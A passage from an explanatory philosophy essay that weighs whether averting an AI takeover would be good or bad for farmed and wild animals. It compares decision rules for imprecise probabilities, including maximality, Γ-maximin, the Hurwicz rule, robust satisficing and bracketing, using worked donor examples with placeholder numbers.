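In reply, Buhler imagined an Anti-Richard, who knows everything Chappell knows but judges that starting a nuclear war would be good, because the survivors might be more peaceful or because aliens with better values might replace us. Buhler asked why anyone, including Chappell, should trust Chappell over Anti-Richard, or trust either over a coin toss. Chappell answered that no neutral procedure can settle this, and that one has to judge which of the two positions is more credible, as with every philosophical question. In a later comment, Chappell wrote that some people can doubt a claim that others reasonably believe. The exchange ended at about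 the same point as in 2025.

### What the exchange settles about animals

Chappell's best examples don't require precise credences. Someone might give a range of 0.75 to 0.98 for the probability that a nuclear war would make the world worse. That range is wide, but if the possible harm is at least as large as the possible benefit, every value in it counts against starting the war. So a person can reject radical scepticism, use ranges and still have firm views about nuclear war. To reach a verdict on averting a takeover, Chappell needs a reason either to be precise or to think that the whole range falls on one side of 0.55.

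The belief Chappell defends most confidently, that it would be bad if everyone died, also helps little here because it isn't about animals alone. A commenter, JoA, pointed out that if small animals are sentient, most of the world's individuals already die prematurely every few weeks. Chappell replied that he had in mind the loss of all future people as well as the deaths themselves. That may be an excellent reason to want humans to survive, but we can't infer from it whether cod and mites would be better off if they did, and few people have a firm intuition about that.

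Chappell discusses a similar case, in which you have heard that clearing forests for factory farms could reduce suffering by reducing the number of insects, but you don't know how credible the claim is or whether insects have bad lives. He says that he can't give the correct expected value in such a case, and that it takes a judgment call. He would call this difficulty rather than cluelessness. But someone who finds the question about AI and animals difficult in this sense hasn't reached a verdict, so in practice she may be as undecided as an agnostic, though more hopeful about what further thought could achieve.

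Chappell does propose a principle that might help. He thinks an action's visible short-run value is some guide to its long-run value, so actions that look good now are more likely than not to turn out well. For animals, the most visible effect of averting a takeover is more farming, so the principle would favour the negative verdict, which is surely not what Chappell had in mind. Buhler remarked that Chappell doesn't advocate human extinction on account of farmed animals, and inferred that he must treat the principle as one consideration among many. Chappell does call it a default that allows exceptions. The principle seems especially weak here because people farm chickens for cheap meat, which is little evidence of what they will do to mites.

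Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the forum received 76 essays in its competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, and that none significantly changed the judges' minds. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni himself and Jesse Clifton, a co-author of work on decisions under cluelessness. Since two of the three had written well-known arguments that cluelessness is a problem, their verdict shows that the argument is hard to refute to its defenders' satisfaction. Chappell never expected to convince them, and says he is only explaining why he remains unconvinced.

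### Did evolution make us value human survival?

Buhler offers a reason to distrust specifically the judgment calls that favor human survival. People who felt optimistic about humanity's long-run future may have had more children and a stronger will to survive, so evolution may have spread their optimism whether or not it was justified. If this explains why people judge human survival to be good, their judgment is little evidence that it is. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument.

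Cody Fenwick, a commenter on the post, objected that Buhler had told a plausible story without showing that it happened. Natural selection can spread a belief only if the tendency to hold it is heritable, and Buhler had given no evidence of that. Fenwick also objected that such stories are too easy to invent. Evolution might equally have favoured pessimism about the future, because it can alert people to danger, or never thinking about the distant future, because that saves effort. Fenwick thinks evolution is more likely to have given us a desire for sex and a wish to care for children than opinions about the value of future populations.

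He also pointed out, as evidence against the story, that many people feel creating additional happy people isn't especially good. If evolution had pushed humans towards wanting a large future population, this feeling shouldn't be so common. Buhler replied that most people who feel this way aren't longtermists, and that he wanted to explain only the beliefs of people who have views about the far future. Fenwick answered that natural selection acts on whole populations, so what people in general tend to believe is relevant.

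Fenwick has the stronger argument. Longtermists are a tiny and recent group, and evolution should have shaped their intuitions in the same way as everyone else's. Buhler says that some selection effect is "trivially" certain and that only its strength is in question, but a very small effect would be no reason to distrust anyone.

Buhler's earlier essay relies on a weaker premise that survives these objections. The premise is only that evolution never weeded out people who misjudged which actions are good for the far future. This seems right, since such mistakes didn't stop anyone in the Stone Age from having children. Buhler concludes that we have no warrant for judgments about which actions are good for the far future.

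The weak step is the one from the premise to the conclusion. Evolution never weeded out people who misjudged electrons either, yet physicists have warranted beliefs about electrons because they can test them. Michael St. Jules made the related point in the comments that the argument assumes a belief can be warranted only if some past pressure favoured getting such things right, which one could deny. Buhler answers a similar objection by saying that evolution did favour basic logic. But we can't yet use logic or experiments to determine whether humans will take wildlife to other planets, and nobody will be around to score today's forecasts. Even without the evolutionary argument, this lack of feedback is a good reason for modesty about *p*.

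Even a sound debunking argument wouldn't support the negative verdict, as Buhler acknowledges about pessimism in general. Suppose someone sets *p* at 0.60 partly because human survival feels like good news for everyone, and then learns that the feeling is a product of evolution. She should stop counting it as evidence. Her new *p* depends on what her other evidence supports, which could be 0.58 or 0.45. If it is 0.45, she should accept the negative verdict, but because of the other evidence. If that evidence supports only a wide range, she becomes an agnostic.

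### How wide should the range be?

If it is arbitrary to say 0.51 instead of 0.52, it seems just as arbitrary to end a range at 0.65 instead of 0.66. The figures of 0.37 and 0.65 also seem arbitrary as endpoints, since neither was meant as an estimate of *p*.

Clifton defends imprecise credences but admits that the boundaries are "hopelessly fuzzy". Magnus Vinding, who shared second place in the forum's competition, objects that a slight change at the boundary can remove a verdict. If *p* runs from 0.37 to 0.54, every value in the range supports the negative verdict. If 0.56 is added, the verdict no longer holds, because that one value doesn't support it, even though all the others do.

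A defender of ranges can reply that fuzzy endpoints don't matter if the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Anyone who starts with 0.37 to 0.65 can lower the upper end to 0.56 or raise the lower end to 0.54 and still have no verdict, because the range still includes 0.55. This is fair, but a defender of best guesses can say much the same. Someone whose best guess is 0.20 could be wrong by 0.3 and still be right that averting a takeover is bad for animals. In both cases, the room for error depends on how far the numbers are from 0.55.

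Ranges also have a drawback that precise credences don't, which *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* brings up. New information can widen a range, which philosophers call dilation, and some people who use ranges would even pay to avoid free information.

Suppose your credence in some claim runs from 0.37 to 0.65, and a friend knows whether it is true. She tosses a fair coin where you can't see it. Your credence in heads is exactly 0.5, so you would happily take a bet that pays $11 on heads and costs you $10 on tails. Before you bet, she offers to tell you whether the claim and "the coin landed heads" match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If she says they match, heads is as likely as the claim, so your credence in heads becomes a range from 0.37 to 0.65. If she says they don't, it becomes a range from 0.35 to 0.63. Either way, you lose your clear reason to take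 the bet, so you might prefer not to hear her answer. That is an odd attitude to evidence, but it may be less odd than inventing a number for a claim you know nothing about.

The width of the range can be made less arbitrary by calculating it from ranges for the inputs to *p*. Let *w* be the probability that wild lives are bad. The table of signs gives an 80% chance that a takeover wipes out wildlife and a 70% chance that humans would shrink wild populations. With those figures, *p* is 0.86 − 0.72*w*, which exceeds 0.55 only if *w* is below about 0.43.

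| Range for *w* | Range for *p* | Expected change for animals | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.90 | 0.21 to 0.54 | −68 to −3 | Negative |
| 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.21 to 0.64 | −68 to +19 | None |

So someone could be very unsure about wild lives, use a wide range and still reach the negative verdict, as long as she thinks it unreasonable to be more than about 57% confident that those lives are good. Buhler comes close to thinking this, but he also considers it reasonable to suspend judgment about wild lives, and a range that stops at 0.45 is hard to defend as suspended judgment. Browning and Veit's arguments seem strong enough to make 0.40 a reasonable value, even if not the best one.

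The other figures should have ranges too, as should the effects that the table of signs leaves out. Including all this makes agnosticism easier to defend, perhaps too easy. If the range for *p* ran from 0 to 1, farmed animals would have to lose more than 100 units before anyone could reach a negative verdict, and no evidence short of proof would help. To be credible, an agnostic has to say which values she excludes and why.

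### Best guesses that change sign

Vasco Grilo is a test case for precise credences because he uses them even on questions this obscure. He reversed his view on helping farmed shrimp twice within six months. He had described donating to the Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity for farmed shrimp, as robustly beneficial in expectation. As Buhler recalled it, Grilo then estimated that helping shrimp increased the number of soil animals, which made it slightly bad. Later he came to believe, weakly, that animal farming reduces the number of nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that they dominate his calculations, and this made helping shrimp good again.

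Grilo's reversals don't show that his estimate was unreasonable on any given day. A precise credence should reflect the evidence you have now, and you can't adopt next month's credence in advance. If your best guess for *p* is 0.56 and you then read something that lowers it to 0.54, the verdict should flip, and it should flip back if you read something that raises it to 0.56 again.

They do suggest that the estimate wasn't robust, and that a positive or negative number can look more informative than it is. If Grilo had used a range wide enough to include both effects on soil animals, he wouldn't have reached a verdict that he later had to reverse. But he also would have had no way to act on the information as it came in, and his latest estimate may be better than his first.

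In *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip*, from July 2026, a forum user asked DiGiovanni for a case in which people had a narrow range of estimates on one side of zero, learned something, and then had a narrow range on the other side. DiGiovanni had cited early efforts to warn people about AI risk, which seemed good at the time and may have backfired. The user doubted that this qualified, guessing that most people involved had been unsure of the sign all along.

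If the user is right, such reversals are weaker evidence for agnosticism than they seem. When people who were already unsure whether an effect was positive or negative change their minds, they only confirm that they were right to be unsure. A reversal from one narrow range to another would be more worrying, because it would show that people had badly underestimated what they were missing. Grilo's word "robustly" suggests that his reversal was somewhat like this, though it is one person's view of one charity.

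The same user asked what it would take to stop being clueless, and whether a good theory of how movements that try to shape new technologies usually turn out would be enough. DiGiovanni suspected not, though he found it hard to say without knowing what the theory would look like. He thinks that enough information about the cosmos and good modelling could in principle end our cluelessness without anyone observing the far future, and that a sufficiently advanced AI might manage it. So his standard is very high, but he doesn't rule out an answer altogether, as Chappell's description of cluelessness might suggest he does. A verdict about animals alone could require less. Measurements of how fish and insects feel would narrow the range for *w*, and if the whole range stayed above 0.43, we could reach a negative verdict without settling anything about the rest of the cosmos.

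## Decision rules when the probabilities are a range

Someone whose range for *p* runs from 0.37 to 0.65 cannot say whether averting a takeover is good for animals, but she may still have money to give away. Suppose she wants to do what is best for animals and has three options. She can support AI safety, which changes expected animal welfare by 200*p* − 110, a value between −36 and +20. She can do nothing, which changes it by 0. Or she can fund work that helps animals directly, such as a campaign against cages for hens, which adds 2 units at every value of *p*.

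To keep the worked example's numbers, suppose also that her support would decide whether humans avert a takeover. A real donation would have a proportionally smaller effect. The +2 is another placeholder.

If she had a single probability, she would compare expected values. Supporting safety is worth 2 units when *p* is 0.56, so she would support safety above 0.56 and fund animal work below it. With a range, she needs a decision rule to determine which options are permissible. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several rules, which lead to different conclusions in this case.

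| Rule | Permissible options |
|---|---|
| Maximality | Safety or animal work |
| E-admissibility | Safety or animal work |
| Γ-maximin (worst case) | Animal work |
| Hurwicz (weighted mix of worst and best case) | Safety if the best case gets more than about 68% of the weight, animal work if it gets less |

### Maximality and E-admissibility

Maximality excludes an option only if some other option beats it under every probability in the range. It therefore excludes doing nothing, because animal work is 2 units better whatever *p* is. Neither animal work nor safety beats the other across the whole range. Animal work is ahead by 38 units if *p* is 0.37, and safety is ahead by 18 if *p* is 0.65, so she may choose either. The statistician Peter Walley uses the name "maximality", and a LessWrong post, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities decision*, tentatively traces the rule to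 the economist Amartya Sen in 1970.

If she couldn't fund animal work, doing nothing would be permissible, since it is better than supporting safety whenever *p* is below 0.55. In the 2019 version of *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen points out that, under maximality, adding an option can generally make one of two permissible options impermissible while the other stays permissible. This seems right here, though it may look odd, because the chance to help some hens is a reason not to leave the money unspent but doesn't settle anything about wild animals.

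The philosopher Isaac Levi formulated a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which permits an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the range. Safety is best above a probability of 0.56, animal work is best below it, and doing nothing is never best. The two rules therefore agree about this donor.

According to Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options but can differ when there are three or more. An example in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, is easy to adapt to animals. One project is worth 10 units if wild lives are good and nothing if they are bad. A second project has the opposite payoffs. A safe project is worth 4 units either way. The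 probability that wild lives are good is between 0.25 and 0.75.

Whatever that probability is, one of the two gambles is worth at least 5 units in expectation. The safe project is therefore never best, and E-admissibility rules it out. But maximality permits it, because neither gamble is better than the safe project throughout the range. Each gamble is worth only 2.5 units at one end.

A donor who can split her money has a good reason to prefer E-admissibility here. Giving half to each gamble yields 5 units whether wild lives are good or bad, which is better than the safe project's 4. Troffaes makes the same point about choosing between options at random. Once such mixtures count as options, maximality also excludes the safe project, and Schervish and colleagues explain that the two rules then agree whenever the range includes its endpoints.

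Splitting doesn't help the original donor in this way. If she gives half to AI safety and half to animal work, the result is between −17 and +11, and both rules permit that split and every other split.

All this assumes that animal work is worth +2 at every *p*. Grilo's reversals about shrimp show how easily that could be false once wild animals are counted. If animal work might do slightly more harm than good, doing nothing could become permissible again, unless the donor sets such effects aside, as people who use bracketing do. If animal work were reliably worth more than 20 units, it would be better than safety work at every *p*, and every rule in the table would favour it.

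### The worst case and the best case

Under Γ-maximin ("gamma-maximin"), you choose the option whose lowest expected value across the range of probabilities is highest. The lowest values are −36 for safety, 0 for doing nothing and +2 for animal work, so the donor should fund animal work. Troffaes compares this to a game against an opponent who picks whichever probability is worst for you.

"Worst case" here means the worst *expected value*, which is milder than the worst outcome. If averting a takeover turned out badly for wild animals, the total loss would be 110 units. The worst expected value is −36 because it includes a 37% chance that wild animals gain.

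A less pessimistic donor could give some weight to the best case as well. This is the Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz. If the best case gets weight *h* and the worst case gets the rest, supporting safety scores:

20*h* − 36(1 − *h*) = 56*h* − 36

Animal work scores 2, so safety scores higher only if *h* is more than 38/56, or about 0.68. A donor who weights the two cases equally gives safety a score of −8 and so funds animal work.

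The weight *h* represents how cautious or hopeful she is willing to be, rather than a probability. But in this example, choosing a weight has the same effect as choosing a single value of *p*, because 56*h* − 36 is the expected value when *p* is 0.37 + 0.28*h*. A weight of 0.65 corresponds to a *p* of about 0.55, and a weight of 0.70 to about 0.57. Someone who adopted a range because she couldn't justify a *p* of 0.57 over 0.55 will find it no easier to justify a weight of 0.70 over 0.65.

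### Changes or totals

So far, the donor has applied the worst-case rule to the *change* each option makes. She could instead apply it to the total welfare of all animals, which can reverse the recommendation.

Suppose that doing nothing leads to an expected total of −50 − 150*p*, and supporting safety leads to −160 + 50*p*. The difference is still 200*p* − 110. Funding animal work leads to a total 2 higher than doing nothing.

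| Option | Total if *p* is 0.37 | Total if *p* is 0.65 | Worst total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −105.5 | −147.5 | −147.5 |
| Support safety | −141.5 | −127.5 | −141.5 |
| Fund animal work | −103.5 | −145.5 | −145.5 |

Safety now has the best worst case, so the same rule with the same beliefs favours it over both alternatives.

In this version of the example, supporting safety is like buying insurance, because safety work helps in the world where animals would otherwise fare worst. If averting a takeover would help wild animals, that is because the takeover would leave them very badly off. The total is then −200 without safety work and −110 with it. If averting a takeover would hurt them, the total is −50 without safety work and −160 with it.

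Ordinary insurance has the same ambiguity. Suppose a policy costs $500 and covers a $100,000 house, and you know only that the chance of a fire this year is between 0.1% and 2%. Buying the policy changes your expected wealth by somewhere between −$400 and +$1,500. If you apply a worst-case rule to these changes, you don't buy, because the worst one is an expected loss of $400. If you apply it to your total expected loss under each option, you buy, because the worst case is $500 with the policy and $2,000 without it.

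Under the Hurwicz rule, a donor who looks at changes supports safety only if she is hopeful, with *h* above 0.68, while a donor who looks at totals supports it only if she is very cautious, with *h* below about 0.14.

It isn't obvious which measure she should use. If she cares about how animals fare, totals seem more relevant, because a hen or a cod experiences its own life, not a change in someone's forecast. But totals depend on every animal, including those she can't affect, and a real donation changes them only slightly. The worst total therefore lies at whichever end of the range makes the rest of the animals' future look worst, and the rule in effect judges her donation as if *p* had that value. To apply the rule, she would have to know how animals fare after a takeover, which is one of the things she is most unsure about.

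Schervish and colleagues note that Γ-maximin violates the standard principle of independence. Roughly, if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third option. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, an entry in the forum's competition for critiques of DiGiovanni, suggests comparing options by the midpoints of their ranges, which amounts to the Hurwicz rule with equal weights. A judge raised the same issue, objecting that adding the same background consequences to both options can flip their ranking. The essay's author replied that the flip may be reasonable, because the background can be bad exactly where one option does best, which changes what we should expect overall.

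Maximality and E-admissibility avoid the problem because under both, you compare the options at one value of *p* at a time, so anything common to all the options cancels out.

### Acting cautiously without a negative verdict

If the donor applies the worst-case rule to changes, she will not support AI safety. Someone convinced that *p* is 0.37 would make the same choice because they expect safety work to harm animals. The donor does not expect that, but she avoids safety work because its expected value *might* be negative, given the probabilities she considers reasonable.

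You can tell a negative verdict from suspended judgment by reversing the choice. If a safety project is already under way and the only question is whether to cancel it, cancelling changes expected animal welfare by 110 − 200*p*, which is +36 if *p* is 0.37 and −20 if *p* is 0.65. The person who is sure of 0.37 should think cancelling would be good for animals. The donor should leave the project alone, because the worst case of cancelling is −20 and the worst case of doing nothing is 0. Under her rule, she neither starts the project nor stops it. If she had reached the negative verdict, she would consider stopping it an improvement.

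An example that Mogensen takes from Daniel Ellsberg also shows that people can prefer one bet to another without believing it is more likely to win. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. When drawing the right colour wins $100, many people would rather bet on red than on black. If they chose red because they thought there were fewer than 30 black balls, they would have to think there were more than 30 yellow ones. They should then prefer a bet on "red or yellow" to one on "black or yellow". Yet many of them prefer "black or yellow", which they know covers exactly 60 balls.

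The worst-case rule favors betting on red over black, because red wins a third of the time and black might never win. It also favors "black or yellow", which wins two thirds of the time, over "red or yellow", which might win only a third of the time. People who make both choices are avoiding unknown odds, so we can't infer from their first bet that they think black balls are rare.

The worst-case rule also gives a definite answer when there is no evidence. If the donor's range for *p* ran from 0 to 1, supporting safety would be worth between −110 and +90, and she would still have to fund animal work. Troffaes contrasts this with maximality and E-admissibility, under which a narrower range leaves fewer permissible options. If evidence lowered the top of the donor's range from 0.65 to 0.55, supporting safety would be worth at most 0 and both rules would exclude it. A recommendation against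 safety under either of these rules would therefore depend on what she knows about animals, whereas under the worst-case rule it may result only from her lack of evidence.

A funder who says she doesn't support AI safety for the sake of animals may believe that safety work harms animals, or she may dislike taking risks with their welfare.

### Does maximality permit too much?

Many people find maximality far too permissive. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* describes a group of beings who will be tortured for life unless somebody acts. The expected effect of acting ranges from preventing all of the torture to adding a nanosecond of it. Maximality permits doing nothing, because acting isn't better under every probability in the range.

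The essay also objects to sudden jumps. In the donor's case, supporting safety could be worth up to 20 units, so it is permissible whether animal work is worth 2 units or 19.9. But if the value of animal work rises by another 0.2 units, to 20.1, supporting safety becomes impermissible. The essay proposes that one option can be better than another to a *degree*, so that choosing it becomes gradually more justified as the reasons for it get stronger.

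A commenter defended maximality by asking where the degrees would come from. Each probability in the range is one admissible way of representing limited evidence. Nothing in the evidence marks any of them as an outlier or as closer to the truth, so if one option is better under some of them and worse under others, the evidence favours neither option. The commenter added that maximality applies only to judgments about which option has the best consequences, impartially considered, so you can still refuse to stand by during torture for other reasons.

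The essay's author answered that we can already tell plausible probabilities from implausible ones, and that it would be surprising if plausibility came in only two grades. This seems right in some cases. Someone who allows any *p* from 0.37 to 0.65 may well find 0.50 more credible than 0.65. But to get a recommendation from that, she has to say how much more credible it is, and if she can do so precisely, she could have averaged the values into a single probability instead of using a range.

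DiGiovanni said he had some sympathy for the criticism of maximality but suspected that the degrees would be as vague as the ranges. When he considers all the consequences of an option, including those nobody has thought of, he sees no reason to call the good end of the range larger or smaller than the bad end. The author thinks a graded approach would still leave some comparisons unsettled, but far fewer.

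The torture case is a weaker objection to maximality when applied to AI safety's effect on animals. It is persuasive because its range is lopsided, with a vast benefit at one end and almost nothing at the other, whereas the donor's range runs from −36 to +20. Comparing midpoints gives −8 for safety and +2 for animal work, but safety would come out ahead if the top of the range for *p* were above 0.75 instead of 0.65. Someone could reject maximality because of the torture case and still consider the question about AI safety unsettled.

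### Ignoring the middle of the range

Critics make the opposite complaint about worst-case rules, that they are too restrictive. Mogensen objects that under Γ-maximin you must act as if the worst expected value were the correct one. He accepts that such pessimism may be rational but denies that rationality requires it. Troffaes allows that the rule is appropriate for someone interested only in the most pessimistic solution. The donor could adopt it as a personal policy of not risking harm to animals, without claiming that everyone with her evidence must do the same.

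She would still have to explain why the rest of the range doesn't matter. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes two climate policies that do about equally well in the most optimistic model of the economy and about equally badly in the most pessimistic one. In the models between these extremes, only one does well. If the other is very slightly better at the extremes, both Γ-maximin and the Hurwicz rule can favour it, although it is worse under all the moderate assumptions.

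The donor's example is too simple to have this problem, because her expected value changes linearly with *p* and so its values at the two ends of the range determine all the values in between. A more realistic model would include ranges for insect sentience, the survival of wildlife and the spread of life to other planets. Two projects could then have the same highest and lowest expected values but differ greatly in between.

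Robust satisficing, a rule used by researchers who advise governments on long-term policy, does take the middle of the range into account. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute, developed a method that uses computer simulations to test policies against many possible futures. They recommend looking for a policy that does acceptably well across as many of those futures as possible. In Mogensen and Thorstad's adaptation to ranges of probabilities, the decision-maker sets an expected value that would be good enough, then chooses the option that reaches it over the largest share of the range.

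If the donor considers 2 units good enough, she should fund animal work, which reaches that level across the whole range of *p*. Safety reaches it only when *p* is at least 0.56, which is about 32% of the range. If she requires 5 units, she should support safety, which reaches that level in about 27% of the range, while animal work never does. The choice depends on her standard, and the RAND researchers apparently let decision-makers set their own.

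Mogensen and Thorstad compare the rule to approval voting, in which each voter can approve of several candidates. Picking the option that is *best* over the largest share of the range would be like ordinary voting, where two similar candidates can split their supporters and lose to a less popular third. With approval voting, adding a second animal charity much like the first wouldn't split their support.

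They also question whether it makes sense to measure shares of a range. If 32% of the range counts as a 32% chance, the donor is treating all its values as equally likely to be correct, and she could average them instead of using a range. They tentatively answer that the values aren't competing guesses at one correct probability, so the share of the range that favours an option isn't a probability, just as a candidate's share of the vote isn't the probability that she is the right candidate. They aren't sure how many people will find this persuasive.

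### Permissible steps to a certain loss

A series of individually permissible choices can leave the donor worse off whatever *p* is. Suppose she has set aside money that would do 2 units of good for animals. She moves it to AI safety, which maximality permits. Before anyone spends it, she moves it back, but fees have reduced the good it can do for animals to 1 unit. Maximality permits this too, because 1 unit is better than funding AI safety at the lower values of *p*.

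Mogensen discusses a similar case from the philosopher Adam Elga, with two bets offered in quick succession. One pays $15 if a claim is false and costs $10 if it is true. The other pays $15 if the claim is true and costs $10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. If the claim is that wild animals would gain from averting a takeover, and its probability is between 0.37 and 0.65, the first bet is worth between −$1.25 and +$5.75, and the second between −$0.75 and +$6.25. Maximality and E-admissibility share the problem that they permit declining each bet, so the donor can pass up a certain $5 without making an impermissible choice.

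Both rules permit such sequences but don't require them. Schervish and colleagues prove that if you accept only the bets a rule requires you to accept, no finite set of them can add up to a certain loss. If the bets together lost money in every case, then under any probability in the range at least one of them would have a negative expected value, so declining that one would have been permissible.

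The donor can also avoid the loss by applying maximality to whole plans and then sticking to the plan she chose. At every value of *p*, accepting both bets is better than declining both, and leaving her money with the animal charity is better than moving it back and forth. But she can then no longer treat a series of choices as rational simply because each choice in it was. When she is deciding whether to move the money back, her reason not to is that she would end up with less than she had at the start, even though she can no longer recover that amount.

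Γ-maximin handles Elga's bets better, provided the donor thinks ahead. If she accepts the first bet, she will accept the second, because that guarantees $5, while declining it would leave her with a bet whose worst expected value is −$1.25. If she declines the first bet, she will decline the second and gain nothing. So she accepts both. But Γ-maximin fails in other sequences of choices. Mogensen reports that it can *require* people to pay to avoid free information in cases where maximality only permits it, so a donor who followed it could have to spend part of her animal budget to avoid learning how fish feel.

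## Setting aside the effects whose sign is unknown

Under every rule in the previous section, the donor has to take wild animals into account, although she can't tell whether AI safety work helps or harms them. She could instead leave them out and base her choice on farmed animals, which she knows are 10 units worse off if a takeover is averted. Basing a choice only on the effects whose direction you can judge is called bracketing.

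Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a precise theory in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. They start from Mogensen's choice between a charity that provides mosquito nets and one that grants wishes to sick children. In their version, nets are worth 10 units to a child who would otherwise catch malaria, and a wish is worth 1 unit to the child who gets it. Future generations lose 100 units if the world runs out of resources and gain 50 if it doesn't. The probability of running out is 0.3 if you grant the wish and anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if you buy nets, because nets might increase the population.

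Granting the wish then has an expected total value of 6, and buying nets has an expected total value between −60 and +15. Maximality permits either. But many people feel that they should obviously buy the nets, however little they know about the population in 300 years. Kollin and colleagues want to explain why that might be right. If nobody can say which gift is better for future generations, then you have no reason to prefer either for their sake, and the nets are better by 10 to 1 on the remaining effects.

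### How the rule works

The first step is to list the beneficiaries, meaning everyone whose welfare the choice might change for better or worse. For any group *S* of them, let *V*(*a*, *S*) be the group's expected total welfare if you choose option *a*. This can vary with the probabilities in your range. *S* is a bracket-set for options *a* and *b* if one of these holds:

*V*(*a*, *S*) ≥ *V*(*b*, *S*) under every probability in the range, or
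*V*(*a*, *S*) ≤ *V*(*b*, *S*) under every probability in the range

A bracket-set is maximal if no larger bracket-set contains it. On this theory, you should choose *a* over *b* if *a* is at least as good for every maximal bracket-set and better for at least one. If *a* is better for some maximal bracket-sets and worse for others, the theory doesn't rank the two options.

For the donor, whose range for *p* runs from 0.37 to 0.65, supporting AI safety compares with doing nothing as follows.

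| Group | Expected change if she supports safety | Bracket-set? |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed animals | −10 | Yes |
| Wild animals | −26 to +30 | No |
| Both | −36 to +20 | No |

The farmed animals are the only bracket-set, so she shouldn't support safety. The campaign against cages adds 2 units for farmed animals, so it beats both safety and doing nothing. Under maximality, she could choose either the campaign or safety, but under bracketing she should choose the campaign.

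Using the largest possible groups prevents bracketing from overriding a clear overall result. If the donor's whole range for *p* were above 0.55, all animals together would form a bracket-set, and she would have to support safety despite the farms.

### Acting against safety work without a negative verdict

Bracketing resembles the argument that the effects on wild animals cancel, because both leave only the −10 from farms. But someone who thinks the effects cancel believes that averting a takeover is bad for animals, while someone who brackets still believes that the total could be anywhere from −36 to +20. Kollin and colleagues allow her to treat the ranking as a claim about which option to choose, not about which is better. Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the paper's authors, doesn't believe that the effects he sets aside cancel exactly, but he thinks that on reflection he would endorse giving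 them no weight in his decisions.

The philosopher Brian Hedden objects to principles of this kind because a small consideration can break a tie only if the other reasons balance exactly. If the reasons concerning wild animals don't, there is no tie for the effects on farmed animals to break. Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because on their theory a beneficiary whose prospects you can't compare gives no reason either way. This reply is consistent, but it relies, as they say, on how well the theory fits common sense in cases like the mosquito nets, and common sense is a much weaker guide to whether humans should stay in control for the sake of cod.

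A donor who brackets may act much like one who judges the effect negative. Suppose she can cancel a safety project that is already under way. Cancelling would gain 10 units for farmed animals, and its effect on wild animals is unclear. Under bracketing, she should cancel, while under the worst-case rule she would leave the project alone. She would also cancel under bracketing if farmed animals stood to gain only a hundredth of a unit, as long as the effect on wild animals remained unclear.

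Bracketing can also rank options in a circle, which can't happen if you assign each option a single expected value. The table adapts an example from the paper. In it, the effects of three projects on wild animals depend on a claim the donor knows nothing about, so her probability for it ranges from 0 to 1.

| Project | Hens | Wild animals if the claim is true | Wild animals if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
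| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

She can't tell whether X or Y is better for wild animals, so she chooses X because it is better for the hens. She chooses Y over Z for the same reason. But she chooses Z over X, because Z is better for wild animals whether or not the claim is true, and their gain is larger than the hens' loss.

Someone could exploit this. Suppose she has X and can swap it now for a slightly worse version of X. If she refuses, she can swap X for Y, and if she refuses that, for Z. She foresees that she would take Z at the last step, and would therefore take Y at the step before. She prefers even the slightly worse X to Y, so she accepts it, although she could have kept the original.

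To avoid this, Kollin and colleagues have her first discard any plan that another feasible plan beats under every probability. This eliminates both versions of X, because Z beats them. She then brackets between the remaining plans and chooses Y. Kollin and colleagues aren't confident that this is the best way to handle a series of choices, because it may not lead her to gather information that would change which beneficiaries she sets aside. A donor who has set wild animals aside might therefore see no reason to pay for research into what fish feel.

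### Who belongs in a group?

So far, the donor has cared only about animals and divided them into farmed and wild. If she also cares about humans, the result depends on how she divides humans and animals into groups. In the table, humans gain either 20 or 5 units if she supports safety, measured on the same scale used for animals.

| What she treats as separate groups | Humans gain 20 | Humans gain 5 |
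|---|---|---|
| Humans; all animals | Support safety | Support safety |
| Humans; farmed animals; wild animals | Support safety | Don't |
| Farmed animals; humans and wild animals together | Don't | Don't |

If all animals count as one group, nobody can say whether AI safety helps or harms that group. The effects on animals are then set aside, and the judgment depends only on the effects on humans, however little they gain.

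With three groups, bracketing sets aside only the wild animals. Humans and farmed animals together gain 10 units in the first column and lose 5 in the second, so she should support safety only if humans gain more than 10. She therefore has to weigh a human's welfare against a chicken's, which people hoped to avoid by looking for work that helps every species. If she can say only that humans gain between 5 and 20 units, the total for humans and farmed animals could be positive or negative too. Bracketing then gives no ranking, because safety is better if she counts only humans and worse if she counts only farmed animals.

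The last row comes from Buhler's essay on AI safety and other species, where he asks why it would be less justified to set aside humans and wild animals together than to set aside all animals together. The combined effect on humans and wild animals could be good or bad, so setting it aside leaves only the loss to farmed animals, and safety work looks harmful again.

Grouping humans with mites is odd, but "animals other than humans" isn't an obviously natural group either, since it puts chickens with copepods and leaves out people. The formal theory can be applied to any set of beneficiaries, so its defenders need a way to choose the groups that doesn't depend on the conclusion they want.

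Even an agreed division can leave the donor without an answer. *Bracketing cluelessness* (Clifton, 2025), a post on the paper, gives the example of getting people to eat fewer animal products. This spares farmed animals, but it may also free land for wild animals, whose lives may be bad. If the change is clearly good for farmed animals and clearly bad for wild animals, and the total is unclear, bracketing gives no ranking. Similarly, if the donor's range for *p* ran from 0.51 to 0.65, AI safety would clearly benefit wild animals and clearly harm farmed animals, and she would no longer have to oppose it.

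### One animal at a time

The obvious fix is to treat every individual, such as a single hen or cod, as a separate beneficiary instead of grouping them as "farmed animals", because only individuals feel things. Kollin and colleagues even suggest dividing each life into short episodes, so that you can set aside the parts you know nothing about.

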